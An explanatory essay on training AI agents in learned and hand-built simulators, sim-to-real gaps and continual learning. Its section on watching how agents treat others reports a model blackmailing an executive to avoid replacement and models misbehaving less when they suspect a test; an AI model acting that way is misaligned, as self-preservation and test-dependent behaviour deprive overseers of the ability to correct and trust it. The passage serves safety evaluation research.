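After learning from demonstrations, SIMA 2 could continue training without people. One Gemini model proposed a task, the agent attempted it, and Gemini estimated a reward from the result. Google DeepMind added these attempts to the training data for the next version, which completed tasks that the earlier one had failed. DeepMind also did this in worlds that Genie 3 had just generated, so learned models supplied the environment, the tasks and the reward.

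This arrangement could give an agent an almost unlimited range of places to practise, but it still depends on human data. Genie learned from video what the world looks like, Gemini learned largely from human text what counts as success, and the agent learned to play from human players. The reward is Gemini's learned judgement, whereas in Go an exact program checks the result. That judgement is still more grounded than a rating of a proposed plan, because it is based on what the agent did.

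In February 2026, the self-driving car company Waymo announced a simulator built on Genie 3. The simulator generates what a car's cameras and laser sensors would detect, including in situations too rare or dangerous to wait for, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

### A language model in the environment's place

For an agent that works with text, a language model can act as the simulator, without any graphics. It reads the agent's action and writes what the environment would have returned. If the agent clicks "Add to basket", the model writes a description of the page with one item in the basket, so the developer doesn't have to build an online shop.

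Meta's DreamGym (November 2025) trained a model for this job on recorded runs from real environments. Another language model had annotated the recordings with explanations of why each action led to its result. The simulating model learned to write the explanation first and then the next state:

minimise −log p(e | h, a) − log p(s′ | h, a, e)

where h is the history, a is the agent's action, e is the explanation and s′ is a description of the next state. When it runs, it also looks up similar recorded steps, which helps it respond in a realistic way. At the end of an attempt, it decides whether the agent completed the task and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The reward is therefore a model's verdict on events that the same model invented.

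DreamGym also generates new tasks for the agent to practise. It measures how much the rewards vary between attempts at each existing task, then produces new versions of the tasks whose rewards vary most. With pass-or-fail rewards, those are the tasks the agent solves about half the time.

The test environments included WebShop, a simulated online shop, and ALFWorld, a set of household tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning used about 80,000 steps of interaction with each environment. Agents trained only in DreamGym did about as well without interacting with either one, although the simulating model had learned from recordings. On WebArena, a set of working copies of websites where large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult, DreamGym outperformed the alternatives by more than 30%. Training first in DreamGym and then for about 5,000 steps in the target environment also worked better than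 training in the target environment from the start. This suggests that developers can use a simulator to prepare an agent to learn from a limited number of real attempts.

These tests compared one artificial environment with another, since WebShop and WebArena are themselves simulators. Alibaba's ZeroSearch (May 2025) trained an agent to answer questions using simulated web searches, then had it use a real search engine. During training, a language model wrote the search results. It could write useful or misleading documents on request, and the developers gradually made the results worse so that the agent learned to cope with bad ones. The reward was based on how well the agent's answer matched a known correct answer, not on the simulating model's judgment.

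The agent then had to use Google. An agent trained with a 7-billion-parameter model simulating the search engine did about as well as one trained on real searches, and an agent trained with a 14-billion-parameter simulator did better. About 64,000 real searches would have cost $587, compared with $71 for running the larger simulator. Search is unusually easy to simulate because the results don't depend on the agent's earlier actions, whereas an online shop has to keep track of what is in the basket.

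Two projects from early 2026 took different approaches to this memory problem. WebWorld, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a simulator trained on more than a million interactions with the open web, enough for it to sustain a simulated session for over 30 steps. Training a 14-billion-parameter agent on these simulated sessions raised its WebArena score by 9.2 percentage points.

In Snowflake's Agent World Model, the language model writes each environment as a program instead of simulating it directly. The system generated 1,000 small environments, each with a database and an average of 35 tools that an agent could call. The database records every order and booking, and the same action always has the same effect. Rewards can also depend on the database's final contents. Agents trained only in these environments improved on separate tests of tool use. The method combines the low cost of generated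 environments with much of the reliability of hand-written rules, though details such as how a typical booking system works still come from the language model.

AutoWebWorld, also from 2026, did the same for websites. A language model lists the states a site can be in and the actions that lead from one to another, and a coding agent turns the list into a working site. Because every correct route is known in advance, a program can check each attempt without a human or a learned judge. The project built 29 sites and collected 11,663 verified attempts at about 4 cents each. A 7-billion-parameter agent trained on them did better than the agents it was compared with on WebVoyager, a test that uses real websites, when each had at most 15 steps. This is stronger evidence than a good score on another simulated site, because the test sites were not built for the agent.

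### Ineffable's simulated worlds

Most of these projects used simulators to give an agent more practice at tasks people already do. Ineffable Intelligence wants simulators to replace human data altogether. Its investors Huang and Lin describe an agent that learns from its own actions "in a world built to teach it". Lightspeed, another investor, writes that the system will act in "engineering environments" and learn from the signals they return.

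In a May 2026 announcement by NVIDIA, Silver said that researchers had largely solved how to build systems that know what people know, and that the harder problem is "how to build systems that discover new knowledge for themselves". The two companies are designing computing systems for agents that learn through simulation and experience. A language model can train on stored text, but an agent in a simulator has to act, observe the result, receive a score and update its policy in a tight loop, so a delay at any stage holds up the others. NVIDIA also expects the experience to be so unlike human language that learning from it may require new kinds of network and new training algorithms.

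These statements don't specify what the simulated worlds will contain. Fast AI Jobs lists a software engineering post at the company in London, and the job title, *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes*, suggests something broader than a set of games. Silver's hires are another clue. Kahn reported that Wojciech Czarnecki, who will oversee the science team, specialised at DeepMind in agents that learn to cooperate or compete. Czarnecki worked on AlphaStar and on agents that played capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena.

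In the capture-the-flag project, a useful precedent, 30 agents played one another on maps that a program generated afresh for each game. Each agent played about 450,000 games and saw only the screen and the score. An outer process adjusted the rewards that each agent gave itself for events such as picking up a flag, with the goal of winning more games. The agents learned to defend their base and follow teammates without human demonstrations. Other agents can make a simple world much harder to master, because every improvement by one changes the problem for the rest. In its June 2026 announcement with Google Cloud, Ineffable says it expects its system to rediscover language. This may require multiple agents, since an agent alone would have no one to communicate with.

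Avoiding human data limits the choice of simulator. A world model trained on human video, or a language model that simulates a website, would reintroduce human data through the environment. Hand-written physics and mathematics would not, because they contain rules but no examples of human behaviour. These rules are still human knowledge, as were the rules of Go given to AlphaGo Zero. An agent could find new designs or proofs in such a world, but it could discover only the physical laws that the programmers had put in.

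The plan also departs from the 2025 essay, in which Silver and Sutton placed the era of simulation in the past and looked forward to agents that learn from streams of real experience. The Decoder describes world models as central to that vision, but in the essay the model could be corrected against the real world, whereas Ineffable plans to train its agent inside the simulation.

An agent could combine the two plans by learning general skills in simulation before it starts on a real stream. Sutton has taken the opposite approach with Oak Lab, whose founders told Sequoia Capital that the world is far more complex than any simulator.

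## Deciding whether a simulator can be relied on

A simulator is worth training in if an agent that improves there also improves in the real environment. Often the agent doesn't, and roboticists call this shortfall the sim-to-real gap. More detailed physics may not close the gap, because it also depends heavily on how long the simulator runs without correction and how hard the agent searches for reward inside it.

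### Small errors and long rollouts

In a rollout, a world model makes a series of predictions, each starting from the one before. Suppose the model predicts an object's position, each prediction adds an error of d, and the object's motion multiplies any existing error by g. After k steps the error is

eₖ = d(1 + g + g² + … + gᵏ⁻¹)

With d = 1 mm, the value of g makes an enormous difference:

| Motion | g | Error after 10 steps | Error after 50 steps |
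|---|---|---|---|
| A ball settling at the bottom of a bowl | 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 10 mm |
| A puck sliding across ice | 1.0 | 10 mm | 50 mm |
| A pole tipping over | 1.1 | 16 mm | 1,164 mm |

In the bowl, errors fade because the ball ends up at the bottom wherever it started. When a pole tips, a slight mistake about its angle leads to a larger mistake about its next angle. A developer who checks only single predictions would find the same 1 mm error in all three cases, so the check has to cover rollouts as long as those the agent trains on.

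Hand-written simulators have this problem too. If the programmer sets the friction slightly too low, a sliding box moves a little too far at every simulated step.

### How agents exploit a simulator's mistakes

A simulator's random errors do more damage when an agent picks the highest of many predictions. Silver and Sutton suggest that a materials simulator could supply the reward for an agent looking for a stronger material. Suppose such an agent considers 1,000 alloys that all have a real strength of 500 megapascals, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 20. The highest prediction will be about 565. If the agent uses more computing to consider a million alloys, the highest prediction rises to about 597, but a laboratory would still measure the chosen alloy's strength as 500.

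If the alloys' true values also vary with a standard deviation of 20, the search finds better alloys, but only about half the predicted gain is real. The simulator is then still useful for deciding which alloys to make and measure.

An agent can perform much worse in the real environment than in the simulator if it finds a situation that the simulator gets badly wrong. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of the shooting game Doom, and scored it by how long it survived. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from producing fireballs, but the monsters in the real game kept shooting.

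Ha and Schmidhuber then made the model's predictions more random, so that such tricks no longer worked reliably.

| Randomness setting | Average score in the model | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random movement scored about 210 in the real game, so the agent with the best simulated score had learned nothing useful. Choosing among these five agents by simulated score would have meant picking the one that did worst in the real game.

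Accumulated error and exploitation show up differently. When errors accumulate, simulated and real runs agree for the first few steps and then drift apart. Real performance tends to stall while simulated reward keeps rising. When the agent exploits a flaw in the simulator, that gap widens as training continues, and real performance may fall below its level earlier in training. The simulator may still predict old recordings accurately at that point, because nobody in them exploited the flaw.

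### Randomising the simulator

Domain randomisation trains one policy on many versions of a simulator. If ξ (xi) stands for the settings that vary, such as friction, mass and lighting, and J(π, ξ) is the average return of policy π under those settings, the developer looks for

the policy π that maximises the average of J(π, ξ) over random values of ξ

In 2019 OpenAI used the method to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, on about 13,000 years of simulated experience. A standard algorithm decided which faces to turn, and the network learned only the finger movements. Training began with a single version of the simulator. Whenever the network performed well at the edge of a simulator setting's range, such as with the largest cube so far, the software widened that range.

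The real hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the solution took 15 turns, and in 20% when it took 26. It also kept working when researchers put a rubber glove on it or prodded the cube with a toy giraffe, though the simulator contained neither. The network's memory may explain this. No single way of moving the fingers suits every version of the cube, so the best policy observes how the cube responds and adjusts, and randomisation had trained the hand to do this as well as to tolerate differences.

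OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021, but other groups kept developing the method. In 2022, a four-legged robot from ETH Zurich that had learned to walk in simulation completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for people. These successes have not yet led to general-purpose robots. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* finds no evidence in the research it surveys that a robot can perform a broad range of tasks for long without on-site help.

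Randomisation protects only against differences that the developer thinks to vary. If every version of an alloy simulator leaves out corrosion, the agent will never learn to avoid it. Very wide ranges can also make an agent perform worse, since a robot that must be ready for ice everywhere may walk slowly on carpet. For office software, the developer can vary page layouts, delays and error messages, but it is harder to list all the ways a colleague might misread an email.

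### Keeping the agent close to real data

Short rollouts limit accumulated error. In the tipping-pole example, one 50-step rollout ends with an error of more than a metre, while the error in five 10-step rollouts, each starting from a recorded real situation, never exceeds 16 mm. Dreamer likewise limits its rollouts to 15 steps and uses a value function to estimate the rewards that come later.

Michael Janner and colleagues at Berkeley tested very short rollouts in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). On a task where a four-legged figure has to run, their method did as well after 300,000 environment steps as a leading method without a model did after 3 million. The environment was itself a physics simulator, so the result shows that short rollouts help with errors in a learned model, but it doesn't measure the gap between a simulator and a physical robot. Short rollouts also cannot take the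 agent far from recorded situations, and any mistake about the distant future becomes an error in the value function.

Another remedy is to lower the reward wherever the model is unsure. The developer trains several models on the same data from different random starting weights and measures how much their predictions disagree. The agent then trains on

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λu

where u is the uncertainty and λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. Suppose one alloy has a predicted strength of 540 with an uncertainty of 5, and another has 565 with an uncertainty of 40. With λ = 1 they score 535 and 525, so the agent picks the safer prediction. With λ = 0.5 they score 537.5 and 545, and it picks the other.

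Tianhe Yu and colleagues used such a penalty in *MOPO* (2020), where the agent had only a fixed set of recordings to learn from. In one test, it had to learn to make a simulated four-legged figure run at an angle, using recordings of the figure running forwards. The agent scored about 2,500 with the penalty, while a similar method without it scored close to zero.

Disagreement between models shows where data are scarce, but it doesn't expose a mistake they all share. Five models trained on a year of strong sales may all predict another strong year and miss a recession. The penalty also discourages discovery, because the options with uncertain predictions are sometimes the most useful to test. An alloy whose properties are uncertain is a poor choice for a bridge but may be the best one to try in the laboratory, so a developer who wants new materials should sometimes test the agent's uncertain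 candidates.

Real experience corrects both faults most directly, especially if it comes from the agent being trained. When an agent has learned to exploit a mistake in the simulator, running it in the real environment produces an example of that mistake, which the developer can add to the simulator's training data. DAgger corrects an imitation learner in much the same way.

The drone Swift shows that correcting a simulator can take little real data. Its developers at the University of Zurich trained the drone in a simulator, flew it, measured how the real flights differed from the predictions, added those differences to the simulator and trained the drone again. In 2023 Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots. However, every race used the same track, and the developers warned that a change in lighting could make the drone fail. In earlier experiments with robot arms,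 Google researchers found that simulated grasps reduced the number of real grasps needed for a given success rate by a factor of up to 50. The DreamGym results also suggest that simulation can reduce the amount of real data needed.

### Testing with real trials

The final check on a simulator is a set of real trials that had no part in building it. Suppose a developer is training a warehouse robot to pick up parcels. A reasonable procedure has four steps:

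1. Before training, set aside two groups of real parcels and locations. Keep both out of the simulator's data, and save one group for the very end.
2. Record some real attempts, feed the same actions into the simulator, and compare the predicted and actual results after 1, 10 and 50 steps.
3. Save several versions of the policy during training, and run each one on the first group of parcels.
4. Choose a version, then test it once on the second group.

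The last step is necessary because the result that scores best may have done so partly by luck. In the Doom experiment, for example, the setting of 1.15 stands out because of its score in the real game, so a fair estimate of how well that agent plays would have to come from new games.

The third step might give these invented results, with 100 real attempts for each version:

| Version | Success in simulation | Success in real trials |
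|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 38% |
| 2 | 65% | 58% |
| 3 | 85% | 60% |
| 4 | 96% | 41% |

The simulator was a good guide to real performance up to version 2. Real gains had stalled by version 3, and version 4 is clearly worse. Versions 2 and 3 are too close to tell apart, because each success rate, measured over 100 attempts, has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Version 4 is probably exploiting a mistake in the simulator, so the developer should watch what it does there.

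A simulator that ranks the versions correctly can help the developer choose between them, even if it consistently overestimates their success rates by 20 points. The exact rate matters when somebody has to decide whether the robot is good enough to release.

A simulator's predictions about rare accidents are much harder to check. If a robot completes 100 real trials without an accident, its true accident rate could be as high as 3%. To support a simulator's prediction of one accident in 10,000 attempts, the developer would need about 30,000 real attempts without an accident. Developers therefore depend on a simulator most for the events that are hardest to test in the real world. They can still check parts of the prediction, such as the robot's stopping distance, but a dangerous combination of conditions that nobody thought of will be missing from both the simulator and the tests.

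### The big world hypothesis

All these remedies assume that a developer can make a good enough simulator. Javed and Sutton doubt this in principle, because their big world hypothesis implies that every approximation of the world, including a simulator, needs continual updating. They call synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

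Updating can beat even the best fixed approximation. Suppose a shop sells 10 umbrellas a day for half the year and 30 a day for the other half, and an agent can store only one number as its prediction. The best fixed prediction is 20, which is wrong by 10 every day. An agent that predicts yesterday's sales is wrong on only two days a year. A larger agent could learn the seasons in advance, but it would still miss slower changes, such as a new competitor or a shift in fashion. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) applies the same point to the agent's design, which will also need to change in ways designers cannot foresee.

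*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) offers a formal reason why making an agent larger could not solve the problem. The paper treats the agent as a program running inside the same universal computer as its environment. It proves that such an agent is equivalent to one that observes only part of an environment with infinitely many possible states, so it remains constrained however much capacity it has. The proof does not establish that the part of the world an agent misses will matter for a particular job. A lift controller, for example, is also part of a very complex universe, but it can work for years without learning anything new.

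The hypothesis also combines two claims, and one can hold without the other. It says that the world is bigger than the agent, so the agent should keep learning, and that the world is bigger than the simulator, so practice in the simulator leaves something out. A simulator could be far too complex for the agent to master and still be quite unlike the real world. Some researchers who study continual learning want a simulator like this. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) calls for one in which extra capacity never stops helping and the best agent of any finite size never stops learning. Its example is a prediction task that can run any computation. So simulators can still be useful for research under the hypothesis, even if its supporters reject them as a substitute for the world.

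Sutton also objects to the kind of simulator developers build. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that treating a world model as a simulator of low-level physics was extremely narrow, as Hu reported in *AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (2026). He thinks a model should answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" Simulating collisions and friction more accurately would not help it do that.

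### What simulation can cover

In Go, the program's rules are the whole environment, so there is no gap between the simulator and the real game. Formal proofs are similar, because a proof an agent finds in a training run is as valid as any other. Javed and Sutton's argument is a weak objection to simulation in these cases. Agents also have plenty to discover in mathematics, though they can't use it alone to find out whether a drug is safe.

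A better reply to the big world hypothesis is that an agent may learn general skills from many simulated worlds even if none of them is accurate. In 2023 DeepMind trained an agent called AdA on a huge range of generated 3D tasks. Given a new task, AdA experimented, remembered the results and improved within a few attempts, about as quickly as people did, without any change to its weights. If such skills transfer, developers don't have to simulate every situation, because the agent will have learned how to deal with unfamiliar ones.

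DeepMind tested AdA on new tasks from the same family of worlds it trained in, which is weaker evidence of transfer than a test outside that family. The robot hand that still worked with a glove on and the AutoWebWorld agent that improved on real websites are better evidence, though both did tasks similar to those they trained on. No experiment has yet shown that skills learned only in simulated worlds are enough for an agent to run a business or do original chemistry.

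Whether a simulator can be relied on for a given task depends on whether it includes the facts that decide success. Walking depends mainly on forces, surfaces and the robot's body, so the developers of the hiking robot only had to simulate enough kinds of slippery and uneven ground, not the Alps themselves. A sales agent's success depends on what customers believe, what competitors do and how both react to the agent, all of which change while it works. Javed and Sutton's argument is strongest for tasks like this. Practice in simulation could still teach the agent to use the order system before it deals with customers.

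### Watching how an agent treats others

Silver has argued that simulation would also help with safety, because developers could see how an agent treats other agents before they release it. In a simulated world, developers can give an agent power over weaker agents without putting anyone at risk, and can replay the same situation with one detail changed.

*LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, a 2022 essay, describes how such a test could work. At the end of a simulated history, the winning agent chooses between giving up its own life to revive and empower all the others, and keeping permanent power at their expense. The developers could also take the other agents, living or dead, out of the simulation and ask which of several worlds they would choose to be revived in. This second test is harder for the winner to pass with a single noble act, because the others can judge how it treated them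 throughout. They may still judge badly, especially if the winner has deceived them.

Bad behaviour in such a test is strong evidence of a problem, but good behaviour is harder to interpret because the agent may be responding to incentives that exist only in the simulation. If it shares food because the others refuse to trade with cheats, that doesn't show how it would treat people who can't detect cheating or do anything about it. Developers could test for this by removing the others' ability to retaliate and checking whether the agent still shares.

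An agent may also recognise that it is in a test. In June 2025 Anthropic put its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The model did so in 55% of runs when it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5% when it wrote that it was probably being tested. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, addressed that weakness in September 2025 by altering what models had written about being tested. Awareness of a test reduced covert misbehaviour, and removing that awareness increased it.

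*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, argues that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how models would act if people could no longer constrain them. The researcher expects models to recognise any situation that tempts them to misbehave as a trick, and to behave well for that reason. This is a serious objection to treating a clean record in simulation as enough reason to release a powerful agent. As a claim about all testing, it goes too far, because a model can still fail a test it recognises, and developers can learn from the failure.

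Silver's plan might avoid part of this problem. Language models have read about AI safety tests, but an agent trained without human text would know nothing about them. The simbox essay relies on similar ignorance and proposes worlds whose inhabitants don't know that computers exist. The protection would last only until the agent learned about people and their technology, which it would have to do for most useful work. By then, the developers would have tested an agent that knew much less than the one they were about to release.

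Developers can reduce the uncertainty by giving the agent limited, reversible powers in the real world and comparing its behaviour with what the simulation predicted. An agent that never abused a simulated budget might start with a real budget of £100, supervised by an accountant. But supervised trials cannot show how an agent would use power that nobody could take back.

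## Continuing to learn in the real world

In a simulator, a developer can restart an attempt, replay it with one action changed, and ignore any damage the agent does. An agent that keeps learning after release has none of these advantages. It learns from one continuous stream of experience, and everything it does affects the situation it faces next.

### What changes when nothing resets

Suppose Silver and Sutton's health assistant advises a user to stop drinking coffee after noon, and the user goes on holiday the same week and sleeps better. The assistant cannot rerun the week without the advice, so it cannot tell whether the advice or the holiday helped. GRPO does not work here because it compares several attempts from the same starting point, and a stream offers only one. The agent has to compare what happened with a prediction instead, as temporal-difference learning does.

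The assistant could separate the two causes by giving the advice only on randomly chosen days. But suppose the user's sleep varies from night to night with a standard deviation of 60 minutes, and the advice adds 15 minutes. Detecting the effect reliably would take about 250 nights with the advice and 250 without, well over a year. Combining data from many users is faster, but it shows what suits the average user, who may differ from this one.

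Conditions also change while the agent is learning. With a step size of 0.1, an estimate moves 65% of the way to a new value in ten updates, while with 0.01 it moves only about 10%. A large step keeps up with change but reacts more to chance variation. The right size depends on the quantity, since a resting heart rate drifts over years but a work schedule can change overnight.

Exploration becomes more dangerous too. If an assistant makes a million recommendations a day and tries something untested in 1% of them, it runs 10,000 experiments a day on people. A developer can restrict it to harmless, reversible suggestions, such as taking a walk earlier in the day, but then it learns nothing about the actions it isn't allowed to try.

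Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026), in *No Reset*, gave agents up to 40 ordinary benchmark tasks in a row and let them keep their conversation and files between tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded about as often as when they started each task afresh, but DeepSeek v4 Pro's success rate fell by 5.9 percentage points. All three models wrote 20–60% fewer tokens, partly because they reused earlier work. They sometimes reused mistakes too. For example, one agent wrote a script for fetching contacts that stopped at 130 records, and reused it in later tasks without checking the limit. Runs with scripts of this kind succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything, though those runs may have been more careful in general.

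### Notes, retrieval and weights

An agent can use past experience in later tasks in three ways. It can keep notes, a short text that it reads at the start of every task. It can keep a large store of records, and software can retrieve the relevant ones into the model's context (the text the model is reading). Or a developer can train the model's weights on the experience.

| Method | Speed | Capacity | Reversibility |
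|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Immediate | A few pages, because the model rereads them each time | Delete the line |
| Retrieval | Immediate | Almost unlimited storage, but only a few records at a time | Delete the record |
| Weights | Usually hours to months | Large, including skills that are hard to put into words | Restore an earlier version, which also loses everything learned since |

Ren and colleagues similarly describe changes to a model's weights as slower but more stable, and changes to its prompts, memory and tools as faster and easier to reverse. The methods also fail in different ways. Notes leave things out, and retrieval misses useful records that don't resemble the current problem. A change to shared weights affects every user, including those whose experience didn't contribute to it.

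Elaborate memory systems have so far done worse than simply keeping the whole conversation. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested agents on series of related problems in six fields. They ran each agent with and without its earlier experience and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (highest possible score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points it was missing, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full conversation in its context, gained 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost more to run than any other system.

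In one of these tests, agents answered 40 questions about a database with obscure table names, and halfway through, a migration renamed the tables. Agents often kept their early mistaken beliefs even when feedback showed their answers were wrong. Memory can make this worse. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may store its own reflections and later retrieve them as if they were facts. Developers can reduce this risk by recording where each memory came from, so that the agent gives measured results more weight than its own guesses.

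Keeping everything in context has limits as well. When Froger and colleagues let sessions grow to 900,000 tokens, all three models did worse at coding, and DeepSeek v4 Pro fell 15.1 points below its fresh-start score. They got better results by training a Meta model on groups of six tasks that followed a long saved session, rewarding its work on each task partly by how well it did on the later ones. On coding tasks unlike those in its training, the model's success rate in long sessions was 6.0 points below its fresh-start rate, compared with 21.9 points after ordinary reinforcement learning on single tasks. This training taught the model to handle a stream of tasks, but its weights stayed fixed during the test sessions.

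### Networks that stop learning

Continued training can cause a network to lose old skills as it learns new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. It can also gradually make the network unable to learn anything new, which is called loss of plasticity.

The standard demonstration of the second problem is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a *Nature* paper that Sutton co-wrote. The researchers trained a network to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, then repeated this with thousands of new pairs. The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early pairs. By the 2,000th pair, it did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and with some settings it did worse.

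The same thing happened in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant learned to walk with PPO while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. It walked well until the first change, then got worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. Many of the network's artificial neurons had become inactive, and the rest had become too similar to one another.

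Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, occasionally replaces a unit that contributes little. After each update, the algorithm revises a unit's usefulness u:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

where h is the unit's output and the sum covers the weights w on its outgoing connections. The algorithm gives the least useful unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the replacement does not disturb what the network already does. New units are safe from replacement for a set number of updates, since they all start with a usefulness of zero. In one experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates.

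Networks with continual backpropagation kept learning throughout the picture tests, and the ant did too when a slight penalty on large weights was added. The penalty alone also preserved plasticity in the picture-pair test. These networks were small, and larger ones lost less plasticity in another test on handwritten digits. Dohare and colleagues wrote that a systematic study of large language models would have been too expensive, so the results do not show whether or how soon such a model would stop learning.

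### Why new skills damage old ones

A network with three weights is enough to show forgetting. Suppose task A requires w₁ + w₂ = 2, task B requires w₂ + w₃ = 4, and all three weights start at 1, so the network already does task A correctly. Training on task B raises w₂ and w₃ equally, because both affect the error equally, and stops when each is 2. The network now does task B correctly, but it gets task A wrong because w₁ + w₂ has risen to 3. It could have learned task B without forgetting task A by leaving w₂ at 1 and raising w₃ to 3, but nothing in task B's data favours that solution.

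The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. In the example, task A's data would pull w₁ + w₂ back to 2. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a released language model whose developers mixed in some of the base model's original training data, along with text the base model had generated. Replay is harder when the old data are private or lost. Developers also have to check the model's behaviour as well as its skills. *CapTrack* (2026) compared training on legal texts with training on general instructions and found that neither consistently caused less forgetting, though general instructions did more damage to some behaviours, including the handling of unsafe requests.

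Reinforcement learning may forget less than imitation because the model learns from its own outputs. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. At similar levels of skill on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability than those trained by imitation. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's behaviour had moved on the new task, measured as the average of

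KL(π₀ ‖ π)

where π₀ is the original policy, π is the new one, and KL is the measure of difference that Dreamer uses for its predictions.

One of their smaller experiments shows why. A network is given a handwritten digit and, if the digit is even, can correctly answer with any even digit. Suppose it starts by answering "2" 60% of the time, "4" 20% of the time and an odd digit otherwise. Reinforcement learning can raise the two correct answers to 75% and 25%, which keeps their proportions. Imitating a teacher that always answers "4" makes the network abandon "2", even though "2" was also correct. When the researchers chose the imitation examples to stay as close as possible to the network's original behaviour, imitation caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Forgetting therefore depends more on the behaviour the network learns than on the training method.

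Two later papers dispute parts of this account. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained image-and-text models on five recent tasks in turn, including navigation and financial charts, and found severe forgetting with ordinary reinforcement learning. They argue that earlier tests used old datasets, which the models may have seen before, and that a small change in behaviour on a new task is weak evidence about behaviour on the old tasks unless the tasks are similar. Their method penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, which reduced forgetting without storing old data.

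Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) defend imitation in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They found that much of the forgetting it causes came from training in steps that were too large. In a tool-use task, smaller steps and smaller batches reduced new skill by about 1 percentage point and preserved 9 points of old ability. In another comparison, a model trained by imitation with gentler settings matched GRPO on the new task and lost almost none of its old ability. Shenfeld and colleagues had also tried dozens of settings, so overly large steps do not fully explain their result.

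Current evidence suggests that learning from its own outputs makes a model less likely to forget old abilities, but doesn't guarantee that it will keep them. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found almost no loss of instruction following in several models after reinforcement learning, but that is only one ability. Developers should therefore test a released agent's old abilities after every update, and choose training settings based on results for both old and new abilities, as Joshi and colleagues recommend.

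### Sutton's OaK architecture

Sutton wants an agent that never stops training. His design is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as "walk until you reach the door". Knowledge is what the agent learns about where each option leads. At a lecture at MIT in May 2026, Sutton illustrated the idea with a video of a baby moving from toy to toy, as The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reported. MIT CSAIL lists five steps, which the example of a rattle can illustrate:

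1. The agent creates a feature, a number it computes from what it observes. This one is high when the toy rattles.
2. It sets itself the subproblem of making the feature high.
3. It learns an option that solves the subproblem, such as shaking the toy until it rattles.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts the situation afterwards and the reward along the way.
5. It plans with the option as a single step, without considering each movement of the hand.

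The agent can then build new features from the old ones and repeat the process, so its plans can cover longer and longer periods. Nobody tells it which subproblems to pose. To keep it from chasing useless goals, the subproblem takes account of the main reward as well. Data Party THU, in *Can the OaK Architecture Unlock General AI?*, give the quantity to maximise as the average of

R₀ + R₁ + … + R_{T−1} + κφ(S_T) + V(S_T)

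where the first terms are the ordinary rewards until the option stops, φ(S_T) is the feature at that point, κ (kappa) sets how much the feature counts, and V(S_T) is the value of the final situation. Suppose κ is 1, the feature is 1 when the toy rattles, and the final situation is always worth 0.5. Shaking the toy costs 0.2 in effort and scores −0.2 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.3. Throwing it at a window also makes it rattle but costs 2, so it scores −0.5. Doing nothing scores 0.5. The agent learns to shake the toy.

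*The Oak Architecture*, from NeurIPS, describes OaK, an agent architecture in which all parts learn continually. Each weight has its own step size, which the agent also learns. These separate step sizes would let some estimates change quickly and others slowly.

Neural networks cannot yet reliably keep learning without forgetting or losing plasticity, and there is no settled method for creating useful new features. The remaining steps of the design depend on solving both problems. Sutton told the MIT audience that the lack of reliable continual learning was the main reason he could not show large-scale examples. According to Hu, Sutton said in July that OaK could not be built immediately and that artificial general intelligence might be 5, 10 or 20 years away.

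According to Sequoia Capital, he is more confident about forgetting, which he calls "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The *Nature* experiments don't establish this, because they tested whether networks could still learn new things. Continual backpropagation leaves useful units in place, but ordinary training can still overwrite their weights.

### Products that learn from their users

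Companies already update products from users' behaviour, though in batches. Cursor, which sells a code editor, described the clearest case in September 2025. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning on whether users accept the suggestions. In the company's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

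0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

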